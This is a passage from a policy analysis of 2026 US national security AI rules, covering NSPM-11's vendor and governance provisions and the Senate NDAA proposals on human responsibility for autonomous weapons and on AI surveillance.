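Suppose the company behind the traveller-scoring tool had a contract that prohibited scoring people by religion, and learned that the agency was doing so. Before NSPM-11, the company might have threatened to switch the tool off. Now it could complain to the agency, go to court or refuse to renew the contract, but the scoring could continue for months. The company might also never find out, because if it cannot reach its model on a classified network, it probably cannot see what people ask the model to do.

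The rule keeps a dispute over contract terms from cutting off software in the middle of an operation. The control over modifications could also help with oversight. Vendors update their models often, and an agency that must approve each material change can test the new version before its staff rely on it. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to wait for permission to fix it. Agencies could avoid most of that delay by approving urgent security fixes in advance.

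Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 also requires the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to order the termination, as far as the law allows, of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers companies working as subcontractors. The government can terminate "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which usually means paying for work already done. Termination for convenience requires no fault, so a company could lose a contract even if it had complied with every term.

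The provision concerns a company's conduct, not the wording of one contract, so Klare goes too far in describing it as a mandate to terminate any AI programme with unauthorised corporate provisions. A single dispute would probably not amount to a repeated pattern. But a vendor that insisted on the same limit with three agencies might reasonably worry about losing all three as customers.

An agency head may keep such a company for up to a year at a time if the relationship is necessary for national security. The head must report each exception in writing to the national security adviser and the President's science adviser within 30 days, and cannot delegate this duty. By contrast, NSPM-11's public text does not require anyone to report the use of an AI tool whose tests were skipped.

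The government also depends less on any one supplier than it did. According to the White House fact sheet, the Defense Department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. A vendor that refuses to sell the next version may lose the business to another.

### The governance policy due in September

Section 3(c) ordered a new policy by 3 September 2026 on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, including "implementation and reporting requirements". The OMB director had to issue it together with the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for these systems. The policy should be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". Section 3(d) set the same deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues".

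A week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity, re-established the committee with four members: the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence, the OMB director and the director of the National Security Agency. The first three act through their chief information officers, and a member of the National Security Council's staff chairs the committee. No civil liberties or privacy official is a member or a named adviser, although the Attorney General may recommend an adviser. The framework, by contrast, gave privacy and civil liberties officials a seat on each agency's AI governance board.

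NSPM-12 might make the new AI policy easier to enforce. Agencies must comply with the committee's directives, and OMB oversees how civilian agencies outside the Intelligence Community follow policies for national security systems. If the AI policy were a committee directive, an office outside the border agency would have to check that the agency obeyed it. The framework did not provide for such an outside check. NSPM-12 also requires agencies to inventory their national security systems every year, but the inventory does not have to show which systems use AI, so it would not replace the framework's list of high-impact uses.

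### What M-25-21 would add

M-25-21 is the best guide to what the new policy might contain. It replaced two categories in the earlier civilian rules, one for AI that posed risks to people's rights and one for AI that posed risks to their safety, with a single "high-impact" category. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety.

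For these uses, civilian agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision should, where appropriate, be able to appeal to a human reviewer. "Suited to the use" is about as vague as the framework's "consideration and/or oversight", but the framework gave members of the public no way to appeal.

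M-25-21 would also fix some of the framework's weaknesses. According to the copy in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), the Chief AI Officer must set up a process for deciding and documenting whether a use is high-impact. Under the framework, an office could decide that its tool was not high-impact without recording the decision. M-25-21 also calls for an independent review before an official accepts the risks of a high-impact use. If an agency cannot properly reduce those risks, it "must cease the use of the AI". The framework directed agencies to mitigate new risks "as appropriate" but did not order them to stop.

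The waiver rules are similar to the framework's. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists two main grounds for a waiver: a requirement would increase overall risks or impede critical operations. The Chief AI Officer must certify each waiver every year and can revoke it. Civilian agencies must also publish a summary of their waivers, whereas the framework would have made only the number public.

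Pilot programmes may be exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out when possible, though agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. This exemption could be troublesome in a national security policy because the border agency could call the use of its scoring tool at one airport a pilot, and it would be unlikely to let suspected terrorists opt out.

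M-25-21 puts more emphasis on promoting AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the civilian rules recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The memorandum also directs agencies to let their heads delegate risk acceptance to officials throughout the organisation, so the person who accepts the scoring tool's risks could be a programme manager under deadline pressure.

A faithful copy of M-25-21 would therefore give the traveller some protections that the framework did not. But it would not restore the framework's nine prohibitions, because M-25-21 has no such list. OMB wrote M-25-21 for civilian work, so it also doesn't cover casualty estimates before a strike or the human role in nuclear decisions. The new policy would need additional rules on these subjects.

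### What has been issued

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, neither the governance policy nor any official confirmation of the classified annex is publicly known. The White House may nonetheless have met the deadlines. The annex could exist without any announcement, and the policy could be on the portal that the committee uses to distribute guidance to the owners and operators of national security systems, which also runs on Secret and Top Secret networks.

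A delay would also be unsurprising, because NSPM-12 gave the committee other work that took up most of the time it had for the AI policy. The committee had 30 days to rewrite its own procedures, 60 days to produce a plan for the following year and 90 days to review all its existing policies.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but its public text never uses the term again. The drafters may have needed the definition for the annex, or they may have forgotten to delete it.

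NSPM-11 also ordered a joint strategy on AI risk management, with baseline security practices, by 3 October. The strategy could restore some required safeguards, but its stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, which are the traditional aims of computer security. The scoring tool could be safe from hackers, unaltered and always available, and still score travellers incorrectly.

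### Four readings of the memorandum

Experts disagree about whether NSPM-11 continued Biden's policy, replaced it or removed it, partly because they compare NSPM-11 with different things.

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in September, saw a more cautious turn in NSPM-11, but he was comparing it with Trump's earlier orders. That comparison has some support. NSPM-11 requires testing, which the Defense Department's AI strategy had listed among possible "blockers" five months earlier. Klare also cites an executive order of 2 June under which AI companies can voluntarily submit powerful models for government review before release. But M-25-21 had already required testing for high-impact civilian AI in 2025, so the change was less sudden than he suggests. His third example, the power to drop vendors, does not show caution about AI. The dispute behind it arose because Anthropic wanted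 tighter limits than the government did.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) compared NSPM-11 with the framework and concluded that Trump had removed the guardrails. The table supports this. EPIC did not mention the governance policy that section 3(c) ordered. That policy could have replaced the guardrails, but six months later no public policy has done so.

EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many of these protections cover other people in the United States too. The wording has limited legal effect, because a memorandum cannot repeal the Constitution or a statute, and NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to respect constitutional protections. It could still affect practice, because a commander who read only NSPM-11 might conclude that there was no need to protect a permanent resident's privacy.

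Vinh Nguyen, in Nguyen and Horowitz, reads the memorandum as a plan for a government that depends on technology it did not build and cannot replicate. In his reading, the government uses contracts and its own testing to make sure it can trust the product, and requires speed and safeguards together. This explains the vendor rules well but fits the rest of the memorandum less well, since NSPM-11 mentions contract clauses only as a way to stop outsiders from disabling or altering a system. It does not expressly require a contract to specify how accurate the system must be.

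Nguyen also writes that Trump's approach brings testing "in-house", in contrast to Biden's voluntary testing of advanced models through a civilian standards body. This contrast describes how the two administrations dealt with AI companies, but the framework had already required agency staff to test every high-impact tool. Assurance of this kind also mainly protects the agency using the tool. The rules on contracts would help the border agency if a vendor secretly changed the scoring tool, but they would not help a traveller whom the agency had misjudged with a tool that worked as ordered.

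Michael Horowitz found "more continuity than change", which is true of the principles. Both the framework and NSPM-11 make humans accountable for AI through the chain of command, call for testing and promise to respect civil liberties. Small Wars Journal noted that NSPM-11 kept the language on human accountability but dropped the layers of review before deployment. Those layers were most of what the policy required officials to do. In June 2025 the border agency had to write an impact assessment and train its analysts in how the scoring tool tends to fail, whereas a year later it had to ensure that the tool was reliable and that someone was in charge.

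The continuity Horowitz described also depends on the people who apply the memorandum. He doubted that many would trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, and wrote that human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. This concern is greater under NSPM-11 than under the framework, which required agencies to produce assessments, inventories and waiver reports that an inspector general or a congressional committee could later ask to see. NSPM-11's public text requires none of these, so an outside investigator may have little to examine except the agency head's assurance that the rules were followed.

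## Attempts to write human control into law

Trump ended the framework with one clause of NSPM-11. Congress had no say because it had never passed any of the framework's rules. A statute is harder to remove because a new president must obey it until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also withhold money and demand reports, as it already does for waivers of weapons reviews. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives.

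The rescission strengthened the case for a statute, but senators had already begun introducing bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced hers on 2 June 2026, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced his on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill reached the Senate on 8 June, so its drafters had probably written most of it before the rescission. Bloomberg Law traced the Senate's proposals to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had drawn attention to how little the word "lawful" ruled out.

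The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the obvious bill for such requirements because Congress passes one every year. The Institute for Law & AI calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. Because these duties are in statute, Trump could not rescind them when he rescinded the framework in June.

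### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate in an 18–9 vote. The draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and adds substantial parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, although Democrats had written both bills.

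Section 1647 of the draft, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make it the Defense Department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with "appropriate human oversight". The committee weakened the oversight language of its model, the Coons-Reed bill, which had called for "continuous and rigorous" oversight.

Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association lists what this would require of a system's design:

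- operators can supervise the system;
- people can intervene in an attack or stop it;
- fail-safes allow manual control;
- controllers receive enough data to monitor the system;
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets; and
- it operates within the law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly defines it as an ability, though it sounds like a rule about whom to blame. A commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop the weapon, and ensure that it complies with the law.

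The Kelly amendment would not require a human in the loop for every strike. Its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it requires supervision only "when appropriate given system design". A company might build a drone with no radio link to prevent jamming, then argue that the design makes supervision inappropriate. A commander could probably still send a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a stretch of desert. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) therefore go too far when they write, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that the measure would block the elimination of human involvement in the kill chain. The amendment would, however, stop the department from dropping the standard of human judgment when it updates Directive 3000.09.

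The committee's text also appears to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a term the directive leaves undefined. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. These levels classify weapons by risk, but neither the definition nor the Coons-Reed bill it comes from specifies how much a person must do at either level.

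The record-keeping rule is more concrete. It would require the software to record the data and logic behind each target. Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether AI helped put the school in Minab on a target list, but investigators with such records could answer that question in days.

The committee would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Kelly's version is modelled on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots report close calls so that others can learn from them. If a drone selected a civilian lorry and its operator cancelled the attack in time, the unit would still have to report the incident. Such reports could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The framework had nothing similar.

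### How the weapons reviews would change

The Arms Control Association says the committee's text would write the directive's existing reviews into law. The Coons-Reed bill, as introduced in the Senate, would change those reviews considerably.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Three senior officials at each stage | Under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
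| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Scope | Autonomous weapons outside four exempt classes | Autonomous weapons and other AI, with ten exceptions |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes too much | Three years, including for similar variants |
| What officials can waive | The senior reviews | The updated legal review |

The bill would start the reviews earlier and repeat them, so an old approval could not last indefinitely. But one official could approve a weapon that now needs approval from three. The under secretary for policy, who works less closely with the engineers than the under secretary for research does, would lose a vote. The directive lets the department waive the senior reviews in an emergency, but never the legal review. Oddly, the bill's waiver would let the under secretary postpone an updated legal review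 during a conflict, when the law of war matters most.

The bill extends the reviews to AI capabilities in general, but its exceptions may undo much of that extension. One exception covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets for a commander fits that description, so the department could argue that it needs no review. Another exception covers non-lethal cyber tools, which would probably include the self-rewriting code on the framework's high-impact list.

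The Coons-Reed exceptions would remove the bill's design and testing requirements as well as the reviews, although its ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply. Under the directive, weapons exempt from review must still allow appropriate human judgment and pass their tests. Those requirements would presumably still cover systems exempt under the bill for as long as the department kept the directive.

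The last exception is for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the congressional defence committees. The exception would then apply unless a committee objected within 30 days. The test is sensible in principle, because a machine could make fewer mistakes than a tired operator. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot veto an executive decision without passing a law, so a court might not uphold a committee's objection.

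The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would do much of the testing. Hegseth had already halved its staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Kelly's bill would add to the office's work by requiring it to certify every weapon that can attack without supervision and retest it after each significant software update. Without more money, the office would either delay weapons or test them superficially.

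### Surveillance at home

The Coons-Reed bill would bar the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause. It makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

The first part of the rule would stop a military intelligence agency that had no warrant from using AI to map people's movements across a whole city from phone records it had lawfully bought. But the exception would allow the mapping unless some other law forbade it, so the ban would add little to existing law.

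Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is clearer. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would require an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for such monitoring and would never allow it solely because of protected activities such as speech. Mapping a city would fail this test because the agency would have no separate reason for each resident. An agency could avoid the framework's ban on tracking people by adding almost any second reason, but under Slotkin's bill that reason would need its own legal basis.

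Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* focuses on weapons. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, it covers systems that identify, recommend or prioritise targets as well as those that attack them. It would therefore apply to much of the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander for each engagement, and that commander would have to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

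A definition in Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill (2026) fits surveillance well because it covers any "dossier, watchlist, score, profile, targeting package" or similar record about an identifiable person. It would cover the traveller's terrorism score if the Defense Department had produced that score.

The Arms Control Association judged the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. This probably made the text easier for Republicans to accept, but it left out the protection that the Anthropic dispute had made most prominent after limits on autonomous weapons.

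### The House version and the bill's progress

The House bill leaves far more to the Pentagon. It requires updates to the department's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* praises the Senate's approach and criticizes a text, evidently the House committee's, that "failed to adopt" stronger rules on human control. The House requirement guarantees little, since NSPM-11 already contains an order to update policy.

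On 16 July, House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, with Valerie Foushee, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill separate from the NDAA. Axios reported that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", supervision from a distance would be enough, which is also a weakness of the framework's "consideration and/or oversight". The bill would exempt missile defence, and its requirement to check AI-generated targets against another source would end after five years.

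Both versions of the NDAA then became caught up in arguments that had little to do with AI:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2026 | House committee approves its version, 44-12 |
| 10–11 June | Senate committee finishes and approves its version, 18-9 |
| 14 July | Senate votes 50-46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed |
| 22 July | House passes its version, 216-212 |
| 27 July | A senator again moves to take up the Senate bill |
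| 18 September | House-Senate negotiations are about to start |

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports the first vote, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists the Senate's votes. Democrats opposed the bill mainly because of the war with Iran. Kelly voted against it in committee, although it contained his provision. House leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identity checks on voters. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that Trump has said he will sign nothing else until that act reaches him, and that Senate Republican leaders say they lack the votes for it.

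In September, the government watchdog group POGO (2026) explained that the Senate could negotiate with the House using the committee's bill, without passing it first. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put AI guardrails in the final act, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee still cited the Senate committee's bill.

As of early December 2026, no agreed text is publicly known, and none of these AI provisions is law. Negotiators could keep the Senate's rules on human responsibility, reduce them to the House's order for a policy update, or drop them. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, both bills lapse. But the committee calls this the 66th annual NDAA, and Congress often passes the act in December.

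### What the bill would restore

The table compares the framework with the Senate committee's text and the two bills behind it.

| Framework rule | Equivalent in the Senate proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons left to Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment, reviews and testing in statute | Stronger |
| Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI | Testing throughout a system's life, under an office outside the programme | Stronger, but only for the Defense Department |
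| Operator training and reporting channels | Training, and a way to report concerns without reprisal, in Kelly's bill | Partly restored |
| Inventories and waiver reports for the White House | Regular reports to the defence committees | A more independent reader, but no public waiver count |
| Tested AI and trained staff for casualty estimates | General testing duties | Partly restored |
| No tracking based solely on protected rights | Ban on monitoring people in the United States, except where lawful | Little added to existing law |
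| Limits on inferring emotions and personal traits | None in either source bill | Not restored |
| No final immigration decisions by AI | None in either source bill | Not restored |
| Warning on intelligence reports written solely by AI | None in either source bill | Not restored |

The largest gap in the Coons-Reed and Kelly bills is that they would bind only the Defense Department, while the framework bound the whole Intelligence Community and departments such as Homeland Security, Justice and State. The Defense Department includes the National Security Agency but not the CIA, the FBI or the border agency with the scoring tool, so the bills would not help a traveller whom the tool wrongly flagged.

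This is partly because the Armed Services Committees oversee the military while other committees oversee immigration and intelligence, but the law does not require it. In 2015 Congress used a defence bill to restrict interrogators across the government, including at the CIA, to the methods in the Army's field manual. Congress could restore the framework's ban on final immigration decisions by AI in the same way.

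Section 1642 of the committee's bill goes beyond the framework by requiring binding security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027. The standards must cover what an agent may do, what data it may reach and how staff should contain it if it acts without permission. They do not have to include human approval for any kind of action.

### The case against a statute

One objection is that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. This concern is reasonable, since a rule that made testers start again after every software update might delay a safer version for months.

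Supporters can answer that Congress revises defence law every year, and that the bills contain ways to adapt. The Coons-Reed approvals would expire after three years, and the separate bill by Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would end its duty to check AI-generated targets after five. The interrogation law offers another model, in which Congress fixed the principle and left the Army to revise its manual. This year's delays weaken the argument about yearly revision, because a dispute over voter identification could have held up a correction to the AI rules for months.

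The easier a rule is to fit to new technology, the less it restrains anyone. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is so flexible that the department has been able to keep it since 2012. Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting duties that do not depend on the technology. For example, a rule that the military must record why it chose a target would make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

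The constitutional objection is that the president commands the armed forces and must be free to decide how to fight. This objection is strongest against a rule that would interfere in a particular battle, but weak against most of these provisions, because the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to fund them. Deciding which weapons the department may buy, and what tests they must pass first, is ordinary work for Congress.

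A president might still sign the act and announce that some of its limits do not bind the commander in chief. Courts would be unlikely to settle the matter, since few people could show that a missing review had harmed them, and the Coons-Reed bill sets no penalty. Congress would have to rely on reports and its control of funding. Coons-Reed would require a yearly report on "the administration of this section", which the department could satisfy in a few pages. Kelly's bill would require a twice-yearly summary of the autonomous weapons in development or in use. Neither bill makes any funding depend on compliance.

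People who want fewer autonomous weapons have a different reason to hesitate over a statute, which would protect the goal of maximising autonomy as firmly as it protects human judgment. A future president who wanted to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons could quickly rewrite NSPM-11, but would need Congress to change section 1647.
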